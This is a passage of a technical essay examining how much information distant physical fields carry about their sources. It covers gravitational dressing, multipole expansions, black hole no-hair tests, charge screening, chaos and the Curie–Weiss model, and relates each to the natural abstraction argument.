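Electromagnetism also involves dressing, but the dressing can be confined to a bounded region. A lone electron's field lines run to infinity, but if a positron is nearby, the lines can run from one particle to the other within a small region. Gravitational field lines can't end this way because there is no negative mass. Donnelly and Giddings cite their theorem that, once gravity is included, any operator confined to a region in ordinary quantum field theory needs a dressing that reaches infinity.

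This undermines the usual definition of locality in quantum theory, which requires operators to commute when they are in regions that no light signal can connect, so that measuring one doesn't disturb the other. Dressed operators generally don't commute exactly, although the discrepancy is tiny when gravity is weak. So general relativity has local field equations, but its quantum version seems to have no strictly local observables.

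### How much information the distant field must contain

A dressing that reaches infinity need not carry much information. Donnelly and Giddings take electric charges in a region and run a field line from each one to a common point inside, then attach a standard outgoing field that depends only on the total charge. Any two arrangements with the same total charge can then have identical fields outside the region.

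The gravitational construction is similar. Lines of gravitational field run from each particle to the common point, where they satisfy the constraints except for terms proportional to the region's total energy, momentum, angular momentum and energy-weighted position. A standard outgoing field cancels these terms. These ten numbers are therefore the only information about the matter inside that the constraints require the outside field to contain, however complicated that matter is. *Gravitational splitting at first order* (Donnelly and Giddings, 2018) extends the result to quantum states, to leading order in κ.

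The result shows what the outside field can be, but a particular object's actual field may reveal more. For example, a lopsided planet left undisturbed for a long time has a lopsided field. The construction hides this by adding gravitational waves that cancel the field's lopsidedness outside the region at one moment and then radiate away.

Suvrat Raju and co-authors argue that in quantum gravity the distant field contains all the information. Marolf's *Unitarity and Holography in Gravitational Physics* (2008) had already pointed out the key fact that gravity's total energy is a boundary term, which can be computed entirely from the field far away. Chowdhury and Papadoulaki's *Recovering information in an asymptotically flat spacetime in quantum gravity* (2022) builds on the work of Raju's group and turns the claim into a procedure for observers near the boundary of space to recover the information.

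Suppose that the interior is in an unknown quantum state ψ. The observers apply a chosen disturbance U near the boundary and then measure whether the total energy is zero. Only the vacuum has zero energy, so the probability of that result is

|⟨0|U|ψ⟩|²

which measures how closely the disturbed state resembles the vacuum. Even the vacuum has quantum correlations between the boundary and the interior. Thanks to these, disturbances near the boundary are enough to build up any state of the whole space from the vacuum. By repeating the test on fresh copies of ψ with many different disturbances, the observers can work out the state completely. (Flat space has infinitely many vacuum states, and the procedure covers low-energy states of massless particles built on one of them.)

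Without gravity, this would be impossible. There would always be some operation confined to the interior that changed the state without affecting anything at the boundary, so the observers could never detect the change. Chowdhury and Papadoulaki argue that no such operation exists with gravity, because every finite-energy excitation leaves some trace at the boundary.

Giddings (2021), in *On the questions of asymptotic recoverability of information and subsystems*, accepts that such a trace exists but doubts that anyone could use it. He considers two kinds of particle with the same mass m, prepared identically. Their gravitational fields are the same, so distant measurements of energy and momentum alone can't distinguish them. A combined measurement of the energy and a distant matter field can, but at distance L the difference shrinks as e^(−mL), in units where the speed of light and Planck's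 constant (divided by 2π) are 1. For neutral particles with the mass of an electron and an observer one metre away, this factor is about 10^(−1.1 trillion).

The exponential factor depends on the particles having mass. The vacuum correlations of massless fields fall only as a power of distance, so this argument doesn't settle the case that Chowdhury and Papadoulaki analyse. Giddings and Donnelly also acknowledge that an exact solution of the constraints might make all the information available from far away. In principle, operators at infinity could then move the contents of a region to the observer. But finding that solution would amount to solving the full quantum evolution of gravity, which nobody has done.

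### What an observer could measure

If Donnelly and Giddings are right, instruments around a sealed laboratory could weigh it, track its motion, measure its spin, map any unevenness in its gravitational field and detect any waves that came out. But the constraints wouldn't require the field outside to depend on what someone had written in a notebook inside.

In Raju's view, the distant field contains the notebook's contents, but reading them takes extraordinary resources. The total energy is a sum over a whole surrounding sphere, so each observer measures only part of it, and they all have to meet to combine their results. Chowdhury and Papadoulaki point out that this takes longer than light needs to cross the region, so nobody learns anything sooner than a light signal could have reached them. The observers would also need many identical copies of the laboratory. The number of measurements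 needed to determine a complete state grows exponentially, according to Geng, Jafferis and colleagues (2025) in *The Fate of Information Localizability and Holography in Quantum Gravity*.

Geng and colleagues ask what is possible with a single copy. They work in anti-de Sitter space, a negatively curved model universe in which light reaches the boundary in a finite time. If the space is otherwise empty, an observer at the boundary can detect that a particle exists before any light from it arrives. The observer couples a pointer to the product of the total energy and a field at the boundary, and sees whether the pointer moves. A more precise pointer disturbs the relative timing of boundary and interior more strongly, which limits how precise the measurement can be. In one worked example, the variance of the result is more than 2,688 times the square of its average, so the noise is about 52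 times as large as the signal. The observer can therefore tell that something is there but not what shape it has.

Even this detection fails if the space already contains matter with strong enough features. One can then specify the particle's position relative to that matter, and the boundary measurement no longer responds to the particle. Uniform dust isn't enough, because it is the same everywhere. The observed universe has many such features, but it is also expanding, unlike flat space or anti-de Sitter space. *Leading gravitational dressing of operators and states in de Sitter space* (2026) addresses the dressing problem for an idealised expanding universe.

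## What the distant field of an object reveals about it

Gauss's law and its gravitational counterpart guarantee that the field outside an object reveals a few totals, such as its charge or mass. The field usually reveals more, and how much more depends on whether the object is at rest or radiating and on what surrounds it.

### The multipole expansion

Take a body of radius a made of charges at rest, and an observer at a larger distance r from its centre. One of the charges, q, lies at distance s from the centre, and γ is the angle between its direction and the observer's. By the law of cosines, the charge is √(r² − 2rs cos γ + s²) away from the observer. Its potential is q divided by that distance, leaving out the constant 1/(4πε₀). Expanding in powers of s/r gives

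q/r + qs cos γ / r² + qs²(3 cos²γ − 1) / 2r³ + …

The term of order l, starting from l = 0, is q · s^l · Pₗ(cos γ) / r^(l+1), where Pₗ is a Legendre polynomial, whose absolute value here is at most 1. Each term falls off one power of r faster than the one before it.

When the contributions of all the charges in the body are added up, the order-zero term depends only on the total charge, which is one number. The order-one term depends on the three components of the dipole moment, which measures how far positive and negative charge are displaced from each other. The order-two term depends on the five components of the quadrupole moment, which describes how stretched or flattened the distribution is. In general, Pₗ(cos γ) is a sum of 2l + 1 products, each with one factor that depends only on the source's direction and one that depends only on the observer's. Order l therefore needs 2l + 1 numbers,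 and all orders up to p need 1 + 3 + 5 + … + (2p + 1) = (p + 1)².

The expansion also works for Newtonian gravity, with masses in place of charges. The gravitational dipole is zero about the centre of mass, so the total mass and the position of that centre determine the first two terms. These are the two quantities that Wentworth's astronomer keeps in *Abstraction = Information at a Distance*. For a star the size of the sun at the distance of the nearest star, a/r is about 2 × 10⁻⁸, and the next term is at most about 3 × 10⁻¹⁶ times the first.

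To bound the error from stopping at order p, let Q be the sum of all the charges with their signs ignored. The omitted terms add up to at most

(Q/r) · [(a/r)^(p+1) + (a/r)^(p+2) + …] = Q/(r − a) · (a/r)^(p+1)

For a/r = 0.1 and p = 3, this is 1.1 × 10⁻⁴ times Q/r, so 16 numbers give the potential in every direction at ten radii with an error of about one part in ten thousand. Q/r is the potential the body would have if all its charges had the same sign and sat at its centre. If positive and negative charges nearly cancel, the error is larger relative to the actual potential. The same accuracy requires 196 numbers at two radii, four at a hundred radii, and only the total charge at ten thousand radii.

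This is a far stronger compression than screening off provides by itself, since that summary describes a body's whole outer layer of atoms.

But distance only weakens the detail. Multiplying the order-l part of the field on a large sphere by r^(l+1) gives the source's order-l moments, so perfect instruments could recover every moment from any distance. The summary is small because real instruments have limited precision. At a hundred radii, the order-three term is at most a millionth of Q/r, too small for an instrument accurate to one part in ten thousand to detect.

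### An algorithm that uses distant summaries

A million gravitating particles form about 5 × 10¹¹ pairs, so simulating them directly is very slow. Greengard and Rokhlin (1987), in *A Fast Algorithm for Particle Simulations*, introduced the fast multipole method, which replaces most of the pairwise calculations with multipole expansions. The work then grows in proportion to the number of particles, N, rather than N².

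Their original version is two-dimensional. The user chooses an acceptable error ε, which fixes the number of terms at about log₂(1/ε), or 20 terms for an error of one in a million. The program divides a square into four boxes, each of those into four more, and so on until there are about as many boxes as particles. It computes an expansion for each of the smallest boxes. For each larger box, it shifts the expansions of the four boxes inside it to a common centre and adds them, which gives an expansion with the same number of terms.

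On the way back down, the program works out the field that distant particles produce in each box. It takes most of this field from the box's parent, then adds the contributions of at most 27 boxes that lie inside the parent's immediate neighbours but are far enough from the box itself. Two clusters are far enough apart if they fit into circles of radius R whose centres are more than 3R apart, so that each extra term at least halves the error. The program calculates forces pair by pair only for particles in the same or adjacent smallest boxes.

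Extra accuracy takes little extra computation. Martinsson (2012), in *Fast Multipole Methods*, says that the computation for N particles in d dimensions, with error tolerance ε, scales as N times the (d − 1)th power of log(1/ε). Anderson, Nelson and Ning have since made the method choose the number of terms separately for each interaction, using a tighter estimate of the error. *On the Approximation of Local Expansions of Laplace Potentials* (2020) points out that a standard three-dimensional error bound isn't always safe, because it covers only one of two truncations in a key step. The paper's own bound covers both and is twice as large.

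Beatson and Greengard, in *A short course on fast multipole methods*, explain the saving in computation with an idealised case in which the influence of a source at y on a point x is a sum of p products, each a function of x times a function of y. Then p totals over the sources determine the field everywhere, however many sources there are. The Coulomb and Newtonian forces don't have exactly this form, but they come close between well-separated clusters.

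This matters for the abstraction argument because the program uses the description in which every particle acts directly on every other. The locality premise fails completely in that description, yet small summaries of distant clusters still work. Their success depends on how smoothly the force varies with position, which one can see without restoring a local interaction graph. The program also doesn't need a single list of objects, because it can treat the same cluster as one summary for a distant particle and as many separate particles for a close one.

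### Interior details with no outside trace

Some details of a body don't affect the field outside it. Newton showed in his shell theorem that a uniform spherical shell attracts anything outside it exactly as if all its mass were at its centre. By symmetry, the field on a concentric sphere around the shell points straight inward and is equally strong everywhere, so it depends only on the enclosed mass. A planet made of uniform concentric layers therefore has the same outside gravity as any other such arrangement with the same total mass. If you hollowed out its core and packed the material evenly into a denser crust, even a perfectly precise gravity meter outside would register no difference.

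The density of a body that isn't a perfect sphere can also change without affecting the gravitational potential outside it. Choose any smooth function f that is zero everywhere outside the body, and change the density at each point by ∇²f/(4πG). By Newton's field equation, the potential then changes by f, so it stays the same outside the body. The density change is negative in some places, but if f is small enough, the existing density keeps the total positive. There are infinitely many independent choices of f. Yurtsever, Marzban and Meilă (2010), in *On the Gravitational Inverse Problem*, describe all the density changes that don't show up in two kinds of data, the potential and the gravity gradient, which is what field surveys most commonly measure.

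*Level-set physics-informed neural networks for domain inverse problems of gravimetry* (2026) notes that very different densities can produce the same gravity measurements. Geologists who use gravity to look for ore or oil therefore need extra information. If they already know how much denser the buried body is than the surrounding rock, for example, the measurements can determine its shape uniquely under certain conditions.

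Two surveyors with identical readings but different assumptions can thus draw different maps of what is underground. They are only guaranteed to agree about the field. This isn't a problem for the natural abstraction argument if gravity is the only connection between inside and outside, because interior differences that don't change the field outside then have no other effects there. But usually there are other connections, such as earthquake waves or a drill.

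### Black holes

A black hole is the extreme case of an object that a few numbers can describe. *Black Hole Spectroscopy and Tests of General Relativity with GW250114* (2025) states the no-hair theorem, by which mass and spin fully characterise a stationary black hole in a vacuum, provided that spacetime outside its horizon has no singularities. Electric charge would be a third number, but astronomers expect it to be negligible for real black holes.

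Such a black hole still has multipole moments of every order, but they aren't independent. *Testing the No-Hair Theorem with Observations in the Electromagnetic Spectrum* (2010) gives the relation, which in units where G and c are 1 is

Mₗ + iSₗ = M · (iJ/M)^l

Here M is the mass, J is the spin, and Mₗ and Sₗ are the moments of the mass and of its rotation. Setting l = 2 gives a quadrupole moment of −J²/M, and setting l = 3 gives a rotational octupole moment of −J³/M². By contrast, *Relating Follicly-Challenged Compact Stars to Bald Black Holes* (2015) says that an ordinary star's outside field depends in principle on infinitely many independent moments, although three quantities approximately fix all of them for very compact stars such as neutron stars.

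A lopsided star that collapses into a black hole radiates away its lopsidedness. *The Kerr Metric* (2014) summarises a theorem by Richard Price in the words "Whatever can be radiated is radiated." Distant observers can therefore receive information about the star's higher moments, which describe its lopsidedness, as a burst of gravitational waves, but the field that remains no longer contains that information. The paper also cautions that the theorem depends on which kinds of matter exist, because some hypothetical fields would give black holes additional properties.

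On 14 January 2025, the two LIGO detectors recorded GW250114, the clearest gravitational-wave signal up to then. It came from two black holes of about 34 and 32 solar masses that merged into one of about 63. Abac, Abouelfettouh and colleagues (2025), in *GW250114*, used the signal to test the theorem. A newly merged black hole vibrates like a struck bell for a few milliseconds. If the theorem holds, its mass and spin determine the frequency and decay rate of every tone. One tone is enough to work out the mass and spin, so measuring a second tone tests the theorem.

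They found the second tone at 4.1σ significance, and its frequency agreed with the prediction to within about 30%. Its decay rate was too uncertain to test. The companion analysis in *Black Hole Spectroscopy and Tests of General Relativity with GW250114* modelled the whole signal, assuming that general relativity is correct up to the merger, and found that the main tone's frequency agreed with the prediction to within a few percent.

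A different event, GW241011, allowed a test using the signal from before the merger, because one of its black holes was spinning fast enough to bulge. *GW241011 and GW241110* (2025) reports that this event tightened the limit on deviations in the quadrupole moment about a thousandfold. *Testing the Kerr hypothesis beyond the quadrupole with GW241011* (Das, Krishnendu and colleagues, 2026) added the first limit on the octupole. The data were again consistent with the prediction, but an octupole nine times too large would also have fitted them. The observations support describing a black hole by its mass and spin alone, but they don't yet exclude fairly large departures from that description.

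### Charge screening

In salt water, a charge's field falls off with distance much faster than its multipole expansion implies. The water contains positive sodium ions and negative chloride ions, each with average concentration c. Near a positive charge, chloride ions gather and sodium ions thin out, and the resulting negative charge cancels the positive charge's distant field. This effect is called charge screening.

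The Gibbs distribution gives the average concentrations where the potential is φ:

c₊ = c · e^(−eφ/kT) and c₋ = c · e^(+eφ/kT)

In the factors eφ/kT, e is the charge of a proton. For potentials well below kT/e, or about 25 millivolts at room temperature, the exponentials are nearly straight lines. The net charge per unit volume is then ρ = e(c₊ − c₋) ≈ −2ce²φ/kT. Substituting this into ∇²φ = −ρ/ε, where ε is the permittivity of water, gives

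∇²φ = φ/λ², with λ = √(εkT / 2ce²)

The length λ is the Debye length. *Nonlinear Electrostatics. The Poisson-Boltzmann Equation* (2018) follows the same route from the Boltzmann factors to the linear equation. Around a point charge q, the solution is

φ = q · e^(−r/λ) / (4πεr)

so the potential is the usual Coulomb potential multiplied by an exponential.

For water with 0.15 moles of salt per litre, about as salty as blood, the Debye length is 0.8 nanometres. Eight nanometres from a charge, screening reduces its potential by a factor of about 22,000. *Charged Membranes* (2016) gives the rule that the Debye length is 0.3 nanometres divided by the square root of the concentration in moles per litre. Even in pure water, where the only ions come from the water itself, the Debye length is only about a micrometre.

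The formula is reliable for dilute solutions. Experimenters have found that above about one mole per litre, the screening length grows as they add salt, instead of shrinking as the formula predicts. *Underscreening and related phenomena in concentrated electrolytes* (2026) lists several proposed explanations, including clusters of ions and slow, glass-like relaxation. *There is Nothing Anomalous about 'Anomalous' Underscreening in Concentrated Electrolytes* (2024) disputes that the effect is anomalous.

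Screening is consistent with the rule that electric flux reveals the total charge at any distance. The cloud of ions around q has a total charge of −q, so the flux through a sphere that encloses both is zero. The ions that moved away leave an excess charge of q at the outer surface of the water. If the water is in an insulated beaker, someone outside can still detect the added charge, but can't tell from the static field where in the water it is.

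After averaging over the salt ions in water, the effective force between dissolved charged molecules has a range of about a nanometre. Their interaction graph is then nearly local, even without the electric field as a variable.

Gravity has no such effect, because mass has only one sign and attracts more mass. Repeating the calculation for a gas of particles of mass m and average concentration n gives, for a small disturbance δφ in the gravitational potential,

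∇²δφ = −(4πGm²n/kT) · δφ

Because of the minus sign, the solutions no longer decay exponentially, and the gas that gathers around a mass strengthens its pull. A planet's mass therefore remains detectable from outside, whatever surrounds it. The calculation assumes a uniform gas, which can't itself be in gravitational equilibrium.

### Light as a counterexample

Salt water screens a static charge within a few nanometres, but visible light passes through because its electric field reverses about 10¹⁵ times a second, far too quickly for the sodium and chloride ions to follow. Light also keeps detail about its source that a static field loses with distance.

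In a wave of wavelength λ (no longer the Debye length), the part of order l falls off steeply only out to a distance of about lλ/2π. From there on, every order falls as 1/r, so distance no longer favours the simple ones. For a source of radius a, orders up to about 2πa/λ are already in this regime at its surface. Orders much higher than that barely radiate. *Upper bounds on absorption and scattering* (2019) counts 2l(l + 2) independent waves up to order l, including both polarisations. Setting l = 2πa/λ gives roughly

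(2πa/λ)²

numbers for each polarisation. For an object with a radius of 5 centimetres and green light with a wavelength of 500 nanometres, that is about 4 × 10¹¹ numbers, 25 billion times as many as the 16 that were enough for a static field at ten radii.

*Waves, modes, communications and optics* (2019) reaches nearly the same figure with a simple geometrical argument. Put a screen at a large distance R, and consider light from two points on opposite edges of the source. As you move sideways across the screen, the difference between the two path lengths changes, and constructive interference can turn into cancellation over a distance of about Rλ/4a. A patch twice that wide, Rλ/2a, can be treated as one independent spot. The number of such patches on a whole sphere of radius R is

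4πR² / (Rλ/2a)² = 16πa²/λ²

or about 5 × 10¹¹ for the same object. R has cancelled, so the count is the same at a metre and at a light year.

*Degrees of Freedom for Radiating Systems* (2024) finds that for a large object of any shape, not just a sphere, the number of degrees of freedom approaches the object's total shadow area measured in squared wavelengths. This number limits how much information the object can send to the far field and how much someone can infer about it from measurements all around it.

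The wavelength therefore determines how much detail gets out. If the same 5-centimetre object emits radio waves a metre long, its radiation is mostly that of a simple dipole with three components, because the object is much smaller than the wavelength. In visible light, detail finer than about a wavelength is lost, including the individual atoms, but the remaining description is still enormous. Beatson and Greengard accordingly treat compression as fundamental to the fast multipole method for computing static fields, but not to the version for waves.

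Dimness alone doesn't destroy the detail either. An object of this size in full sunlight reflects roughly 5 × 10¹⁸ visible photons per second, or about ten million for each patch. As the light spreads through empty space, the patches grow at the same rate as the light thins, so each patch still receives about ten million photons per second at any distance. Dust and other sources of light can obscure the detail.

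The size of the observer's instrument is the main limit on the information it receives. At ten metres, the patches are 0.05 millimetres wide, and a pupil 3 millimetres across covers about 2,800 of them. At a hundred metres it covers about 28, and at a kilometre it covers less than one, so the object looks like a point of light. A large enough telescope at the same place would recover the detail.

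This makes it harder to defend Wentworth's claim that low-dimensional summaries capture what is relevant far away. A blank page and a page of small print have almost identical gravitational fields, but a distant observer with a good telescope can read the print. The count of 4 × 10¹¹ is a maximum, and the light from a smooth ball of uniform colour takes far fewer numbers to describe. For richly textured objects, though, any small summary has to come from noise, limited resolution or what the observer chooses to keep.

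Requiring observers to share a concept can also exclude details from it. Two people on opposite sides of a statue see none of the same surface, so only one of them can see scratches on the front, but both can estimate the statue's height and position. A natural latent must be recoverable from each view alone, so it leaves out the scratches even though the light carries information about them. Such a latent may not exist, since it must also account for all the correlations between the two views.

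### Which meanings of locality hold

With fields included, all of these examples satisfy the first three meanings of locality (local interactions, finite speed and screening off), at least in classical physics. The static and equilibrium calculations don't test the speed limit, because nothing in them changes. The examples differ on the last two meanings:

| Example | Do correlations fade with distance? | Is a low-dimensional summary enough? |
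|---|---|---|
| Static charges or masses | Yes, as powers of distance for instruments of fixed precision, with fine detail fading fastest | Yes, at limited precision |
| A black hole that has settled down | The mass remains detectable far away, while the spin's effects fade faster | Yes: mass, spin and possibly charge |
| A charge in salt water | Yes, exponentially, for the static field within the water | Yes, but only because almost nothing remains to summarise |
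| Light from an object much larger than the wavelength | Not through distance alone, if observers can collect all the light | Not in general, unless noise, limited resolution or the observer discards detail |

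## Faint distant forces as a source of noise

Nothing blocks gravity, so every body in the observable universe slightly alters the path of every molecule on Earth. In 1914 the French mathematician Émile Borel estimated that moving one gram of matter by one centimetre on Sirius would change its pull enough to send the molecules of a gas on Earth along completely different paths in well under a second.

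The physicist Michael Berry went further in 1978 and considered the effect of a single electron at the edge of the observable universe. Palmer (2023), in *Superdeterminism Without Conspiracy*, repeats Berry's reasoning and finds that uncertainty about the electron's position makes an air molecule's direction completely uncertain after about 50 collisions. A lecture note by Hammett, citing a textbook exercise, gives about 60. An air molecule collides about seven billion times a second, so either number of collisions takes less than ten nanoseconds.

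These estimates look like a problem for the natural abstraction argument's claim that detail gets lost over distance, because a minute detail seems to cross the universe and make a large difference.

### How collisions magnify an error

Treat air molecules as hard spheres of radius R that travel an average distance l between collisions. If a molecule's direction is wrong by a small angle Δθ, it reaches the next collision displaced sideways by about lΔθ. Striking a sphere off-centre by an extra distance x changes the direction of the rebound by about x/R. Each collision therefore multiplies the error by about l/R, and after M collisions it is

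(l/R)^M · Δθ

In air at sea level, the mean free path l is about 68 nanometres and the molecular radius R is about 0.18 nanometres, so each collision multiplies an angular error by about 380. An error of 10⁻¹⁰⁰ radians reaches the order of one radian after 100/log₁₀(380), or about 39, collisions.

Palmer's main example is a butterfly in the Andromeda galaxy, 10²² metres away, that moves a wing weighing a hundredth of a gram by one centimetre. To estimate how far the change in the wing's pull shifts a molecule, he multiplies that change by the square of the time between collisions. Dividing this distance by R gives an angular error of 10⁻⁹⁰. If the error grows by a rounder factor of 1,000 per collision, it reaches order one after 30 collisions.

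This overstates the effect, because nearly all of that change in pull is the same for every molecule. A uniform pull moves the molecules, their container and the Earth together, which leaves the collisions as they were. Only the tidal part, the difference in pull between one place and another, can alter them. If a mass m at distance r moves towards two molecules by Δr, and the molecules are l apart along the same line, their relative acceleration changes by

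6GmlΔr / r⁴

This is 3l/r times the change in the pull itself, or about 3 × 10⁻²⁹ for the butterfly. The reduction adds only about ten collisions to Palmer's 30, because the error grows exponentially.

The same method, with the sea-level values for air, gives these results:

| Change in the outside world | First angular error, in radians | Collisions until the error is of order one |
|---|---|---|
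| A 70-kilogram person one metre away shifts by 1 cm | 2 × 10⁻²⁷ | about 10 |
| One gram on Sirius moves by 1 cm | 7 × 10⁻¹⁰⁰ | about 38 |
| An electron 46 billion light years away is missing | 1 × 10⁻¹³⁷ | about 53 |

For the missing electron, what matters is its whole tidal pull, 2Gml/r³. The figure for Sirius is still slightly too low, because moving the gram pushes the rest of the star the other way. The star's centre of mass stays put, and only its quadrupole and higher moments change. This weakens the effect by another factor of about a hundred million and adds three collisions to the figure.

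### Influence without usable information

In this classical model, the electron completely changes where a molecule goes, yet nobody could learn anything about the electron by watching the molecule. An example with single bits shows how this is possible. Let D be a distant bit and N the result of a fair coin flip. A nearby bit M equals D if the coin lands heads and the opposite of D if it lands tails. For either coin result, flipping D flips M. But M is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whatever D is, so the mutual information I(D; M) is zero. Only someone who knows how the coin landed can work out D from M, so I(D; M | N) is one bit.

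In the gas, the coin corresponds to everything else that affects the molecule. To detect the electron, an observer would need to know the starting positions and velocities of the surrounding molecules to about 137 decimal places, and the pull of everything else in the universe equally well. Palmer believes that gravity makes the universe a holistic system, but he accepts that this sensitivity alone doesn't make the flap of a distant wing vital information about anything here.

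An exact Markov blanket around Wentworth's closed box would have to include the gravitational field at the walls to more than a hundred decimal places. If the blanket left out the field, someone who knew the molecules' exact starting state could learn about distant matter from their later motion. Someone who knew the starting state to fifty decimal places could not detect the electron, because the initial uncertainty would reach order one after about 19 collisions, long before the electron's effect did. So the walls and contents form only an approximate blanket.

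### What survives in a box of gas

Once noise has this effect, it helps the abstraction argument. Soares, who criticised Wentworth's mathematics, explains his own hopes for natural abstractions with the example of predicting the velocity of one numbered particle in a box of gas after a long time. Someone who knew the starting conditions exactly enough, and had enough computing power to simulate the whole history, could do it. Anyone with much less can do no better than the Maxwell–Boltzmann distribution, which gives the spread of velocities in a gas with a known average energy. For nitrogen at room temperature, the prediction is that each component of the velocity is zero, give or take about 300 metres per second.

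A much more capable predictor could see hardly any further ahead, because predicting each additional collision requires knowing the starting state to about 2.6 more decimal places. Fifteen decimal places are enough for about six collisions, which take less than a nanosecond, while predicting one second ahead would require about 18 billion. Soares concludes that even a superintelligence would have to use the concept of energy, or something equivalent to it, to predict the particle's velocity.

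The molecules' total energy stays predictable because collisions don't magnify errors in it. A slightly different collision angle changes how two molecules share their energy, but not its sum. A faint outside force can change the total a little, and that change stays about as small as the force that caused it.

A theorem of Henri Poincaré may explain why so few quantities survive. A mechanical system described by 2n positions and momenta has 2n − 1 independent quantities that never change, an enormous number for a gas. According to Principe's history of kinetic theory in France, Poincaré argued in 1892 that energy is generally the only one that is a well-behaved function of the positions and momenta. Borel later added that some components of momentum or angular momentum can qualify too, depending on the outside forces. The remaining quantities can jump with the slightest change in the state,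 so an approximate measurement can't determine them.

This gives some support, at least for gases, to the low-dimensional summaries that the Telephone Theorem doesn't guarantee. The support is limited because Principe notes that modern authors have questioned Poincaré's theorem in light of work that Andrey Kolmogorov began in 1954. That work showed that when a system is close enough to a perfectly regular one, most of its motions stay regular and preserve far more detail than just their energy.

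### Is the detail erased or only hidden?

One could object that these pulls are not noise, because they all obey exact laws. In *Science of Chaos or Chaos in Science?*, Bricmont distinguishes determinism, which concerns how nature behaves, from predictability, which concerns what people can observe and compute. A clock locked in a drawer still runs deterministically, even though nobody outside can see its state.

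Bricmont's simplest chaotic system takes a number between 0 and 1, multiplies it by ten and drops the digits to the left of the decimal point. Starting from 0.3141592, it gives 0.141592, then 0.41592. The rule is exact, but every step discards one digit of the starting number, so someone who knows only the first ten digits cannot predict anything about the result after ten steps.

The objection is correct for an isolated gas. Principe describes an example of Poincaré's in which many small planets start in a line and circle the sun at slightly different speeds. They eventually look evenly spread, but they lie along a spiral wound too tightly to see. Reversing all the motions would bring back the line. In classical mechanics, reversing every molecule in a perfectly isolated gas would likewise return it to its earlier state, so the collisions have only hidden the detail.

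Outside forces prevent this reversal. If a person standing a metre away moves a centimetre, the classical molecules deviate from their paths after about ten collisions, and the earlier state never returns. The detail now depends on exact relations between the gas and everything that has pulled on it. Palmer argues that no computer could track these relations, because the electrons in its own chips would affect the molecules, and the program would have to include a representation of itself.

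The abstraction argument concerns what observers can learn, so this practical loss of information is enough for the argument. But the loss then depends on the limits of observers as well as on physics, because someone who knew the exact state of the whole classical universe would never lose any information.

Quantum mechanics changes the estimates more seriously. Two nearly identical quantum states of an isolated system stay nearly identical, so a tiny disturbance doesn't grow exponentially. Its effect depends on how far it shifts the phases of the system's waves, and a shift much smaller than one radian changes almost nothing. The distant electron's tidal pull shifts the phases in a litre of air by less than 10⁻⁹⁰ radians per second, and Borel's gram shifts them by less than 10⁻⁵⁰, so neither noticeably changes the probability of anything the molecules might do. The collision counts measure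 how unstable classical mechanics is, not how real molecules respond to such faint forces.

Stronger disturbances do have an effect. *Chaos and the semiclassical limit of quantum mechanics* (Berry, 2001) considers Hyperion, a potato-shaped moon of Saturn that tumbles so chaotically that its motion can't be predicted from its earlier motion after about 100 days. If Hyperion were completely isolated, quantum interference would replace the chaos with more regular motion after about 37 years. But sunlight prevents this. A single photon has only about 10⁻³⁸ of the moon's rotational energy, yet it shifts the relevant phases by roughly 10¹¹ radians, which destroys the interference and lets the chaos continue.

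Air would also be noisy without the influence of distant galaxies. Over one mean free path, quantum uncertainty spreads the position of even the most sharply localised nitrogen molecule over about 0.6 nanometres, which is wider than the molecule. The abstraction argument can therefore rely on quantum uncertainty and nearby disturbances to make microscopic detail unavailable.

### Noise that reaches the weather

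Microscopic noise can have large effects. Palmer says that once something has disturbed the molecules of the atmosphere, fluid motion turns the disturbance into uncertainty about large-scale weather, such as a tornado in Texas, in only a couple of weeks. Summaries are supposed to capture large objects like tornadoes, but whether a tornado forms can depend on detail that any manageable summary leaves out.

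This is a problem for the definition of a summary, P(Y | f(X)) = P(Y | X). Let X be the exact state of the atmosphere today and Y the weather in three weeks. In a classical model without outside disturbances, X determines Y, but a map of temperatures, pressures and winds leaves many possibilities for Y open, so the map doesn't meet the definition. The missing detail is irrelevant only in the sense that nobody can measure and use it, so the definition has to refer to what observers could know about X.

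The effects of the noise are limited. As Hammett points out, butterflies can't make it snow in New York in July. They can make it rain six times that month instead of seven, or on the 28th instead of the 30th. Forecasters can predict the climate, meaning the statistics of the weather, even though they can't predict the weather on a given afternoon three months ahead.

Amplified noise also harms prediction more than it harms shared concepts. Nobody can foresee the tornado weeks ahead, but once it forms, observers in many places can estimate its position and size. In the party game, this would be like one player making a random mistake that every later player copies faithfully, so that they all know the mistake even though it contains no information about the original message.

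## Systems in which everything interacts with everything

The pull of a distant galaxy on an air molecule matters at most as noise, but in some systems each part responds mainly to the combined influence of all the others. These systems lack the nested Markov blankets that the abstraction argument relies on. A very simple magnet shows that they can still have small summaries.

### One number that makes the spins independent

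The Curie–Weiss model has N up-or-down spins like those of the Ising model, but its energy depends only on their sum, M = s₁ + s₂ + … + s_N:

E = −(J/2N) · M²

Squaring M produces a term of the same size for every pair of spins, however far apart they are. Campa, Dauxois and Ruffo (2009) explain in *Statistical mechanics and dynamics of solvable models with long-range interactions* that the factor 1/N keeps the energy per spin finite as the magnet grows.

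If g stands for J/kT, the Gibbs distribution gives each arrangement a probability proportional to e^(gM²/2N). The Hubbard–Stratonovich identity rewrites this as an integral over a new variable x:

e^(gM²/2N) = √(gN/2π) · ∫ e^(−gNx²/2) · e^(gxM) dx

One can check it by completing the square in the exponent. M now appears without a square, so the last factor splits into one piece per spin:

e^(gxM) = e^(gxs₁) · e^(gxs₂) · … · e^(gxs_N)

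The expression inside the integral can therefore serve as a joint probability for x and the spins. Given x, each spin points up with probability e^(gx) / (e^(gx) + e^(−gx)), independently of the other spins. So x is an exact mediator for all N spins at any temperature.

Given the spins, the new variable x follows a bell curve centred on their average, M/N, with standard deviation 1/√(gN). For a million spins at g = 1.5, x is the average spin plus noise of about 0.0008. Physicists call a shared influence like x a mean field because it replaces the separate influences of all the other spins on each one.

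Adding x turns the interaction graph into a star, with x at the centre and one edge to each spin. Introducing the electric field similarly removes direct links between charges, but x has no location and is linked to every spin.

A theorem of Bruno de Finetti shows that systems with other energy functions can have such a mediator too. Variables are exchangeable if reordering them never changes the probabilities. Any infinite exchangeable sequence of two-valued variables is a mixture of independent sequences, so a single hidden number, the probability of "up", screens off the variables from one another. Finite exchangeable sequences don't always have this form. Two coins that always land on opposite sides are exchangeable, but no mixture of independent, identical coins behaves like that. *Semicircle law for a matrix ensemble with dependent entries* (2014) uses the Hubbard–Stratonovich identity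 to show that Curie–Weiss spins do have this form, even when N is finite. The ordinary Ising model doesn't, as *A surrogate by exchangeability approach to the Curie-Weiss model* (2023) points out. Its spins have particular neighbours, so swapping two of them can change the probabilities.

### What each half of the magnet reveals

A natural latent must also be recoverable from separate parts of the system. To test this, divide the spins into two equal halves. The most probable values of x satisfy

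x = tanh(gx)

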